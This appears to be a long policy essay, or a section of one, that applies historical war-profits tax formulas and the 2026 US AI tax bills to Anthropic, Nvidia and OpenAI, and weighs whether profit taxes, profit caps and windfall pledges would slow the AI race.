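The frontier labs whose accounts are known would owe little or nothing under the American war-profits formulas, because they report operating losses. Nvidia, which sells them chips, would owe more than $160 billion for one year under each of three formulas: the 80 percent war-profits tax of 1918, the War Policies Commission's 95 percent tax on income above a three-year average, and Senator Nye's 100 percent tax on profit above 6 percent of a company's value.

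### Do the labs have profits to tax?

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its result for the first half of the year depends heavily on how one measures it:

| Measure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, without share-based pay and some donations | Profit of $1.6 billion |
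| Cash from operations, minus capital spending | Surplus of $3.4 billion |

The net loss has little to do with running the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, traces $72.4 billion of it to notes that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a cost. That increase would probably not count when calculating income tax.

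*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues from Anthropic's cash flow that the company is already profitable. But Anthropic attributes part of the improvement in cash to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. The operating result is probably the closest of the four to what a profits tax would measure, since companies can generally deduct what they pay employees in shares.

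Anthropic had another operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This brings its nine-month operating loss to about $1.3 billion. On the adjusted measure, it earned 15 percent of revenue in the quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which brings its nine-month adjusted profit to about $4.2 billion.

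OpenAI was much further from a profit in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that the press made public.

### Three formulas applied

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January. Nvidia (2026) reported net income of $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion for the first two quarters of fiscal 2027, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives $65.3 billion for the third. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's profit will be $248.6 billion. The actual figure will probably be higher, because Nvidia expects revenue to rise from $115.8 billion in the third quarter to about $130 billion in the fourth.

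Nvidia earned $72.9 billion and $120.1 billion in the two previous years. The other inputs below are assumed round figures: a profit of $30 billion in fiscal 2024, an average profit of $6 billion a year before the AI boom, and invested capital of $20 billion before the boom and $150 billion now.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are harder to classify because they combine AI with much older businesses. They sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its models, and Amazon and Google also own stakes in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked more income from its stake than from advertising in one quarter of early 2026.

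The last column of the table shows a hypothetical company of this kind. It earns $150 billion from advertising and cloud computing and loses $20 billion on its own AI models, for a total profit of $130 billion. Its profit averaged $50 billion before the boom and $80 billion over the past three years, and its capital has grown from $250 billion to $300 billion. All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

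| | Anthropic, operating result | Anthropic, adjusted result | Nvidia | Mixed company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | −1.3 | 4.2 | 248.6 | 130.0 |
| Invested capital | 141.1 | 141.1 | 150.0 | 300.0 |
| **War-profits tax of 1918** | | | | |
| Exempt: pre-boom average plus 10 percent of added capital, or 10 percent of all capital | 10.6 | 10.6 | 19.0 | 55.0 |
| Tax: 80 percent of the rest | 0 | 0 | 183.7 | 60.0 |
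| **War Policies Commission** | | | | |
| Exempt: average of the previous three years | 0 | 0 | 74.3 | 80.0 |
| Tax: 95 percent of the rest | 0 | 4.0 | 165.6 | 47.5 |
| **Nye bill** | | | | |
| Exempt: 6 percent of capital | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Tax: 100 percent of the rest | 0 | 0 | 239.6 | 112.0 |

Anthropic's figures cover nine months, so the table allows only three-quarters of a year's exemption on its capital. The table counts everything Anthropic had raised by June as capital, although the 1918 act would have excluded any notes that investors had not yet exchanged for shares. For Nye's bill, the table substitutes invested capital for the value that each company declared for itself. The old taxes applied to profit before ordinary tax, but the table uses Nvidia's net income, which is after tax, so it somewhat understates what Nvidia would have owed.

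Even Nvidia's smallest tax bill is about five times Anthropic's total revenue for the nine months. The result does not depend much on the assumptions. If Nvidia's capital were $300 billion instead of $150 billion, its tax under the 1918 formula would be only $12 billion lower.

Though written for powder makers and shipyards, the formulas suit Nvidia fairly well, because it sells a physical product at a large profit, has a record from before the boom, and gets 93 percent of its revenue from data centers. On these assumptions, Nvidia's yearly profit has grown about fortyfold, compared with about fifteenfold for DuPont between the years before the First World War and 1916. Nvidia would keep $64.9 billion under the 1918 formula and, like DuPont after the taxes of 1918, would still be far better off than before.

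### Gains that appear first as share prices

Anthropic's owners became much richer in 2026 while the company reported operating losses. The company was worth $183 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). By the spring, investors were valuing it at $965 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading on November 19 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

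Some of that increase is money investors put in, but the gain is still about $1.34 trillion after subtracting everything Anthropic had raised by June and the full $81.3 billion from the public share sale. None of the three formulas would apply to this gain until Anthropic had turned investors' expectations into profit, and by then the race might be over.

The government could instead tax the rise in share value, and some American bills of 2026 would tax shares. A 5 percent tax on $1.34 trillion would raise about $67 billion. It would also tax the expected profits of winning the AI race before companies earn them, since a high share price is partly a bet on winning.

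Taxing share value is difficult because share prices move quickly. Anthropic opened at $111.50 a share, which valued it at $2.01 trillion, and closed the same day at $97.17. A 5 percent tax on the company's value would have been about $13 billion higher at the opening price than at the close. Averaging the price over several months would help, but investors could still pay tax on wealth they later lost, unless they could claim a refund. A lab short of cash would have to sell shares to pay the tax or hand shares to the government.

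Part of the gain already shows up as income at other companies. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027 Nvidia earned $53.5 billion from operations but reported net income of $58.3 billion after tax, so it must have had several billion dollars of other income, probably gains on investments. A tax based on published accounts would therefore charge Nvidia or Amazon when a lab they had invested in became more valuable, whereas an ordinary income tax usually applies only when the investor sells.

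### What a lab can deduct

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, $3.15 billion on personnel, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Much of this spending is meant to produce better models and more customers in later years, but it reduces profit now, so a lab that spends more to move faster has less profit to tax.

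In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which it wrote in its filing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss, which it blamed mainly on this expense and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Some of the rented computers presumably served paying customers, so Anthropic could not have kept the whole $5.0 billion as profit by going without them.

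A government could make labs spread the cost of research over several years, much as arms makers had to spread the cost of factories before October 1940. If half of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, or $4.5 billion, went to research, and the company could deduct only a fifth of that $4.5 billion at once, its operating loss of $693 million would become a taxable profit of about $2.9 billion. Under the Commission's formula, the government would then take $2.7 billion.

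This may be the most useful of the repairs for slowing AI, because it makes research more expensive. It would also help to protect the leaders, since Anthropic could afford to pay tax on money it had already spent, while a new lab might not. Tax inspectors would have to decide which computers were doing research and which were serving customers, and a lab can switch the same chips between the two within minutes.

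Anthropic's pay in shares came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $286 million a year earlier, for about 5,300 employees. If Anthropic could not deduct this pay, its operating loss would become a profit of $1.5 billion. But employees already owe income tax on the shares, so the government would tax the same pay twice. Labs could also avoid a rule against deducting it by paying in cash, unless Congress limited the deduction for large salaries too, as it did for shipbuilders in 1936.

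### Capital that is mostly cash

An exemption based on invested capital works well when owners' money has gone into shipyards and steel mills. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June but still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Allowing a 10 percent return on everything it had raised would exempt $14.1 billion of profit a year, even though more than nine-tenths of the money raised had not been spent.

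Anthropic has little physical capital. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026. Most of its value comes from knowledge: its models, methods and the people who understand them.

A lab has usually already deducted the cost of the research that produced that knowledge, so including the knowledge in the capital that determines its exemption would give it relief twice for the same spending. If Congress made labs spread research deductions over several years, it could reasonably count the costs they had not yet deducted as capital.

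A better measure would exempt a return on the owners' cash that the company had used in the business, excluding cash it merely held. Anthropic had used about $9.4 billion by June, so a 10 percent return would exempt less than $1 billion a year. The government would need to track each owner's payments, and companies would argue about which cash they needed for the business. The exemption would also grow as a lab spent more. If Anthropic put another $100 billion into data centers, it could earn an extra $10 billion a year free of the special tax. A law meant to slow AI could exclude money spent after it passed.

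Labs also rent most of their computing power. Tully puts the total value of seven Anthropic contracts at $630 billion and says the company cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount. None of the $630 billion would count as invested capital under the old rules. A data center would count if a lab paid for it by selling shares, but not if the lab borrowed the money. A high tax that used this base would encourage labs to sell more shares and own more of their equipment. Anthropic has already started to buy chips for some of the data centers it uses.

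Nye's declared-value method would work even worse. Nvidia's stock market value was $3.6 trillion in November 2026. If it could declare that figure, it could keep $216 billion under his bill and would owe $32.6 billion, instead of the $239.6 billion in the table. Companies in the 1930s exploited the same weakness on a smaller scale.

### Companies without normal years

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, $386 million in 2024 and almost $4.6 billion in 2025. It has no ordinary year to serve as a baseline. Under the Commission's formula its normal profit is zero, so the 95 percent rate would apply from its first dollar of profit.

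If Anthropic made a profit of $10 billion in 2027, the Commission's tax would take 95 percent of it. The remaining $0.5 billion would be a return of about 0.4 percent on the money Anthropic had raised by June 2026. Under the 1918 formula, the company could keep the whole $10 billion, because that is less than a tenth of its capital. By contrast, the two taxes would take broadly similar amounts from Nvidia.

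A minimum exemption based on capital would avoid the harsher result but would bring back all the difficulties of measuring capital. The tax authorities could also look at similar companies, as they eventually did for the Newport News shipyard. For Anthropic, the closest comparison would be OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025.

Nvidia made profits before the boom, but its last three years all fall inside it. Nye and Lundeen raised this objection to a three-year average in 1937. Averaging Nvidia's last three years gives it an exemption of $74.3 billion. With its pre-boom average, the exemption would be $6 billion, so Nvidia would owe the Commission's tax on another $68.3 billion and pay about $65 billion more.

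Waiting would make this worse, because if the tax began a year later, the three baseline years would include fiscal 2027 and the exemption would almost double to $147 billion. A law could prevent that by using fixed baseline years from before the launch of ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom in late 2022, with an allowance for capital added since. But by 2030 those years would be close to a decade old, and the tax would treat every kind of growth since the baseline as a windfall, including growth from products unrelated to AI.

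### Profits inside larger companies, and abroad

The mixed company in the table owes between $47.5 billion and $112 billion in tax, all of it on profits from its other businesses, because it is losing money on AI. The AI loss also lowers its tax bill, which works against slowing AI. Under the Commission's formula, a $20 billion loss saves $19 billion in tax, so the owners bear only $1 billion of it. They could expand the AI business at very little cost to themselves, while an independent lab with no other profits would bear its losses in full.

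To stop this, the government could require companies to report AI as a separate business and bar them from deducting its losses from other profits. Nvidia already reports its data center sales separately, and they were $107.6 billion in the third quarter. Profit is harder to separate than sales because the parts of a company trade with one another.

An AI division might take in $25 billion from customers and use computers that cost the company $10 billion to run. If the company's cloud division charges $10 billion for the computers, the AI division makes $15 billion. If it charges $30 billion, the AI division loses $5 billion. The company's total profit before tax is the same either way, but an 80 percent tax on AI profit would raise $12 billion in the first case and nothing in the second.

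Officials could insist on the price an outside customer would pay. Anthropic's experience suggests that they would still have a wide range of prices to choose from, since computing rented at short notice costs much more than computing under a long contract. They would also have to decide how much each company earned when one sells the other's model. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nobody can say exactly how much of the profit on an online advertisement comes from the AI that chose it.

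A company can do the same across borders. A shipyard stays where it is, but a lab can transfer the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary to use them. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of taxable excess profit at home and pays $9 billion of that abroad in license fees. An 80 percent tax would then raise $0.8 billion instead of $8 billion.

Many countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large international companies. In this example, that minimum would raise another $1.35 billion, so the lab would still pay barely a quarter of what it owed before it moved the profit. The minimum would have to be close to the special rate to work. The home country could instead charge the difference on its companies' foreign profits, without waiting for others to agree. But this would encourage labs to move their headquarters and would not apply to foreign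 rivals. In Gan's model, taxing only one of three labs reduces the danger much less than taxing all of them.

### No declaration of war

The 1918 act could define war contracts by the dates of American entry into the war and the armistice. An AI race has no such dates, so Congress would have to decide when the emergency began and how to tell when it had ended.

The tax could start when AI reaches a certain stage. Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," which would bring extra safety rules into force under its policies. A tax that began at that point would apply just as the danger was growing. But the company measures this progress itself, and the tax would give it a large financial reason to find that it had not yet met the definition. An outside agency could do the measuring if it had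 access to the labs' unreleased models.

A simpler trigger would be the combined profit or computing expenditure of the largest labs. Accountants could check either figure, but neither would measure danger well, and labs could delay sales or purchases to stay below the threshold. Congress could avoid both problems by making the tax permanent, but it would lose an argument that helped wartime governments, which could ask companies to accept very high rates because the rates were temporary.

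### What a wartime buyer could see

The governments of both world wars also had the advantage of buying the goods themselves, which no tax formula supplies. In the Second World War the American government was the main customer for the country's warships, aircraft and ammunition. Its auditors could inspect a contractor's costs, its buyers could offer less for the next ship, and from 1942 its renegotiation boards could reopen the contract.

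More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and the five largest together supplied only about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic billed 80 percent of its sales in the first half of 2026 by usage, often without a long-term commitment from the customer. A renegotiation board would therefore find few contracts worth reopening. It would have to judge the whole company's profit, without the bargaining power of a customer who could take its business elsewhere.

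AI labs' contracts with their suppliers are much easier to find. A handful of suppliers provide most of Anthropic's computing power, and by November its purchase and lease commitments came to $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. A government could require every lab, including those that have not sold shares to the public, to report such agreements, and so learn how much computing power each lab expected to have and when. It would have to keep this information secret because rivals would value it, and the reports alone would not give it any power to change the contracts.

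### Would taxing Nvidia slow the labs?

Nvidia has the profits, but a tax on profit alone would probably do little to slow its customers. In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's chips and other products cost it about $25 for every $100 of sales. If the government took 80 percent of the other $75, Nvidia would still keep about $15, before its other expenses, and so would still want to make the sale. If it was already charging the most profitable price, the tax would also give it no new reason to charge more.

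The company also does not need all of its profit to keep producing. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks, according to Xinhua. A tax could take much of that money before affecting the supply of chips.

The effect on risk is less certain. Nvidia orders parts long before it sells the finished products, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists its supply commitments at $390 billion, up from $279 billion. Suppose it considers ordering another $10 billion of parts. There is an 80 percent chance that it will sell the chips for $40 billion and a 20 percent chance that demand will collapse and the parts will be worthless. The table shows the average result for Nvidia if it gets no tax relief for the loss:

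| Tax on profit | Gain if the chips sell | Loss if they do not | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.0 billion | $10 billion | Gain of $22.0 billion |
| 80 percent | $6.0 billion | $10 billion | Gain of $2.8 billion |
| 95 percent | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $0.8 billion |

Nvidia would still order the parts at 80 percent, because its margin is so large, but not at 95 percent. But it could normally deduct the $10 billion loss from its other profits. It would get no relief only if a slump wiped out those profits or the law forbade the deduction.

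If Nvidia did cut back, its customers might buy elsewhere. Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. A tax on suppliers would need to cover chips that a company makes for its own data centers, even though the company doesn't sell them and so shows no profit on them. Chinese labs could also rely on Chinese suppliers. In its forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia already assumes it will sell no data-center computing products in China.

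A tax on each chip sold would affect the labs more directly, because suppliers could pass part of it on. Chips and similar equipment make up around 80 percent of the cost of a data center. If suppliers had passed on all of a 20 percent tax on this equipment, Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.4 billion higher, and its operating loss three times as large.

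## Profit limits the AI industry set for itself

No law has capped a frontier lab's profits, but from 2019 to 2025 OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. This is the closest the AI industry has come to testing a profit limit.

### A hundred times the investment

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a "capped-profit" company that outsiders could invest in and the nonprofit would control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Employees' returns were also capped. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples.

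OpenAI's profit cap was meant to spread an enormous gain beyond its investors. Sam Altman said in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe," and that one group of investors should not have all of it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of the company's later restructuring, quotes the remark.

An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch worked out when OpenAI announced the plan. How valuable the company had to become before this mattered depends on how much of it the $10 million bought. Suppose investors valued OpenAI at $3 billion, so that the money bought a third of 1 percent, and later share sales halved that fraction:

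| Value of OpenAI | Stake without the cap | Stake with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $167 million | $167 million |
| $500 billion | $833 million | $833 million |
| $600 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $16.7 billion | $1 billion |

OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it removed the caps in October 2025. On these assumptions, the cap never reduced the first investors' returns. Without the later share sales, it would have begun to do so once the company was worth $300 billion.

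A limit this high also has little effect on the decision to invest. An investor might see a 2 percent chance that $10 million will turn into $10 billion, and otherwise expect to lose it. The average payout is $200 million without the cap and $20 million with it, which is still double the investment.

Profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the lab. A profit limit slows a race only if the people who set the pace lose something by it, and here those people would have decided how to spend the excess. The cap therefore reduced the potential gain for investors much more than for the lab.

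### How the cap came off

Press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, which adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, the $1 billion limit would double in about four years and pass $6 billion in ten. A stake below the limit that grew by less than 20 percent a year would never reach it.

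In November 2023 the nonprofit's board briefly fired Altman. Investors reportedly became unwilling to accept the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 OpenAI made plans to end it. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* lists former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of California groups among the plan's opponents. OpenAI conceded in May 2025 and left the nonprofit in charge, but it still intended to remove the profit caps. According to Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, OpenAI said the remaining changes would satisfy a commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. SoftBank's board had approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

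Since October 28, 2025, all of OpenAI's owners have held ordinary shares with no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

This gave the nonprofit more if OpenAI did fairly well and less if it did spectacularly well. The caps' total was never public, but suppose they had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion:

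| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | None | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares |

The bottom row is the kind of outcome that Altman had described in 2020.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, said the change simplified the company and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most work. OpenAI also said the new structure would help it raise capital and keep talented staff, almost the same reason it had given for adopting the capped structure in 2019.

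Critics disagreed about how valuable the old structure had been. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said it had already failed. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), he accused OpenAI of "rushing risky technologies to market" far more than Microsoft and Google, which had no cap. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, a commentary from the same month, said ordinary shares could be "a fair compromise" because the old arrangement had made the company much harder to invest in. Elon Musk, an early backer, sued for $150 billion over OpenAI's move away from its original structure, and a jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

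### Did the cap slow OpenAI?

In 2019 OpenAI said it was developing only new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI to work out how to earn a return. In late 2022, with its profit cap still in force, it released ChatGPT and set off the AI boom.

A lab can move very fast under a profit cap of 100 times the investment, as OpenAI did. This is weak evidence about tighter caps, because OpenAI's had probably not yet cost anyone money. OpenAI's main rivals also had no such cap, and restraint by one lab does little to slow the others. No one can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without the cap, and it might have raised more money sooner.

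Investors' behavior is more informative. SoftBank made a very large payment conditional on ending the old structure. The restructuring changed several things, so the caps may not have been SoftBank's main concern. Still, the episode suggests that a profit limit can restrict a lab's funding once the lab is valuable enough for the limit to matter, much as Baruch warned in 1935 about war plants.

Other investors may have cared less about the cap. When large technology companies were reportedly considering a stake in OpenAI in 2024, Fortune (2024) suspected that they mainly wanted to stay close to the company and secure access to its technology. A profit limit would do little to discourage investors with that motive.

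OpenAI's profit cap was a private agreement, so the company could remove it when it needed new money from investors who disliked the cap. Investors could not have negotiated away a law this way, although arms makers did get Congress to suspend their profit cap in 1940. A law could also cover every American lab, so investors could not escape the limit by choosing a different American lab.

### The Windfall Clause

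Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a promise that would apply to a company's profit instead of its investors' returns. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, outlined the idea, and O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a longer report of the same name. A company would sign a binding contract, well before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, to give part of them away for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on its yearly profit before tax as a share of world output. They suggested these rates as an illustration:

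| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | None |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

In the paper's example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

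If world output is about $120 trillion today, the 1 percent rate starts at a profit of $120 billion and the 20 percent rate at $1.2 trillion. A lab with no profit would owe nothing. Nvidia would owe about $1.3 billion on the $248.6 billion it may earn in fiscal 2027. The war-profits tax of 1918 would have taken $183.7 billion of the same profit.

The clause was designed to spread wealth and help people who lost their jobs to AI, at little expected cost to the signer. The low cost would make companies more willing to sign and help managers defend the promise in court, since under American law they are expected to act in their company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Discounting future payments by 10 percent a year, they put the present cost of signing at $649 million. The same assumptions seem to give a figure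 closer to $1 billion, but even that is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic was worth when it first sold shares to the public.

The clause was also meant to let signers gain from every extra dollar of profit and stay competitive with companies that had not signed, so it would do little to slow the race. In Gan's model of the race, a 20 percent tax on the prize would lower the threshold for accepting a month's delay only from 8.3 to about 7.4 percent.

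The model by Bova and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, a promise to give away 10 percent of the winner's profit would raise the chance of avoiding disaster only from 20 to about 22 percent, even if every company valued the donations as highly as its own profit. Making the race completely safe would take a promise of 80 percent.

Bova and colleagues are optimistic that companies would keep such a promise. In their model, even the leader usually prefers a strong clause to none, because it makes disaster less likely. OpenAI's cap is a reason to doubt this, since the model omits outside investors, who can refuse to pay for the next data center until the company changes its terms.

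*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause could even make the race worse. A chief executive who owns a few percent of a company might end up directing the donation of half its profit. Someone with strong political aims might find control of a vast charitable fund almost as attractive as personal wealth, and would be alarmed if a rival controlled one. The 2020 report sketches independent trusts to handle the money, but the essay's author replied that no company appeared to have set one up, and suggested that all the labs name the same beneficiaries in advance. If the labs valued those beneficiaries equally, each would lose less when a rival won.

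O'Keefe and colleagues thought taxation might be better overall, but that persuading a few companies would be quicker than winning a political majority. Later proposals have taken both approaches. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has worked on plans for a Windfall Trust, a fund that everyone on Earth would have a share in. The organization now called the Windfall Trust has published a proposal for a progressive global corporate tax.

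The labs now favor giving away shares, which have value even when a company makes no profit. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, to which AI companies would voluntarily donate stock (Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026)). Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into its own fund. A gift of a fixed percentage works like a flat tax, so it leaves the race unchanged.

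Anthropic's board can add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. If that value rose from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would gain about $82 billion, and the other owners would receive the remaining 89 percent of the increase.

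### Founders who promise to give their money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Each holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth roughly $20 billion at the price of the public sale. The pledges total $112 billion and would leave each founder with about $4 billion. The company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes reports that the founders have not decided when to give or to whom.

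The founders can give the shares away without losing control. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a company they own holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, although a separate trust elects most of the board.

Anthropic's founders may not be motivated by wealth. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride discussing which charities could do the most good (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). People who give up shares but keep votes may care more about influence over AI, or about developing it before someone they trust less. A profits tax would not remove either motive. DuPont was willing to build the plutonium works at Hanford with almost no profit, for a fee of one dollar.

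The pledges are limited evidence for this, even if the founders keep them. Four billion dollars is still a fortune, and people who want to give money away have a reason to want more of it. In October, the pledges were worth almost $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Three weeks later, the public sale had added more than $30 billion to what the founders could give.

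The other reading is that the founders' motives matter less than their investors' money. The founders own less than a tenth of the company. About half of the employees take part in a program for donating shares, but investors have made no comparable commitment. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, despite their different legal structures, because they must keep raising capital.

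OpenAI's history fits this well, since the company removed its profit caps even though a nonprofit controlled it. Anthropic's fits less clearly. Less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, which suggests that founders with enough votes can tolerate some investor displeasure. Six weeks is a small test, though, and shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still decline to buy more shares.

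Both readings could be true of the same lab. Its leaders might want to reach powerful AI first for reasons of their own, while its investors fund the attempt because they expect a profit. A tax could then slow the lab by driving investors away, without changing its leaders' ambitions, unless a government or wealthy donors replaced the money. Donors would find that hard, because the founders' entire $112 billion would cover only an eighth of Anthropic's existing purchase and lease commitments.

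## The American AI tax bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to help workers who lose their jobs or to raise revenue. ITEP, a tax research group, sorts the options under discussion by three aims: sharing AI's gains more fairly, dealing with particular harms, and giving the public a stake in the companies. It does not list slowing the race as a separate aim.

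The table shows the three main plans and two narrower bills on data centers, which Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, also describes:

| Sponsor | Who would pay | Base and rate | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts | 50 percent of the company, in newly issued shares | Public ownership and payments to Americans | Introduced June 18, sent to the Senate Finance Committee |
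| Representative Greg Casar | Large developers and sellers of AI models | 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of revenue, rising with unemployment | Jobs programs | Introduced August 6, sent to two House committees |
| Senator Ron Wyden | Data center operators, except small local ones | A low single-digit percentage of receipts | Help for affected workers and communities | Staff proposal of August 6, with a draft bill promised for the fall |
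| Senator Mark Warner | Owners of AI data centers | No immediate write-off of equipment | Ending a tax break | Introduced July 21 |
| Representative Andrea Salinas | Data centers above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity | Housing, public lands and infrastructure | Introduced in August |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Half of every company

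Sanders said his tax would fall on the largest AI companies' shares, which he described as far more valuable than their profits, Leddy reports. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the government. The bill covers data centers, AI chips and advanced robots as well as large models, so it would apply to Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) reports an estimate of $7 trillion for the fund, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total.

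This tax works even if a lab has no profits, but it shrinks everyone's gains alike. Like any flat tax, it would leave the labs in Gan's model racing as before.

The bill could slow later share sales by requiring a company to give the government one share for every share it sells to investors. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. The government would own half of the company, including the new data center, but would have paid nothing toward it. The data center would have to be worth $20 billion for the private owners to break even. If the rule had applied to Anthropic's $81.3 billion public sale in November, the company's existing private owners would have lost about $41 billion to the government.

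A lab could avoid this cost by borrowing or spending money it already had. The government would then bear half the cost of a data center as well as take half the gain, so a $10 billion data center would need to be worth only $10 billion to break even. The rule would therefore hurt a lab that had to sell shares soon much more than Anthropic, which has large cash reserves. Paying employees in shares would also cost the private owners twice as much as paying them in cash.

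The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. Google could no longer pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, and Amazon and Google would apparently have to give up their stakes in Anthropic. The separated AI companies would need money from outside investors, who would be subject to the rule on new shares. This separation could slow a lab inside a rich parent company more than the 50 percent tax would.

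But the $200 million threshold counts only receipts. A lab that sold nothing and put all its computing power into research would owe no tax, even if it was leading the race.

Sanders wants the shares partly for the votes that come with them. "The public has got to have a significant seat at the table," he said, according to Newsday. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Its goals would include public safety and worker welfare, and its directors could pursue them even if doing so reduced the company's profits. The academics who first proposed such a tax write in an article for the LPE Project that they also wanted the public to have a voice inside the largest AI companies.

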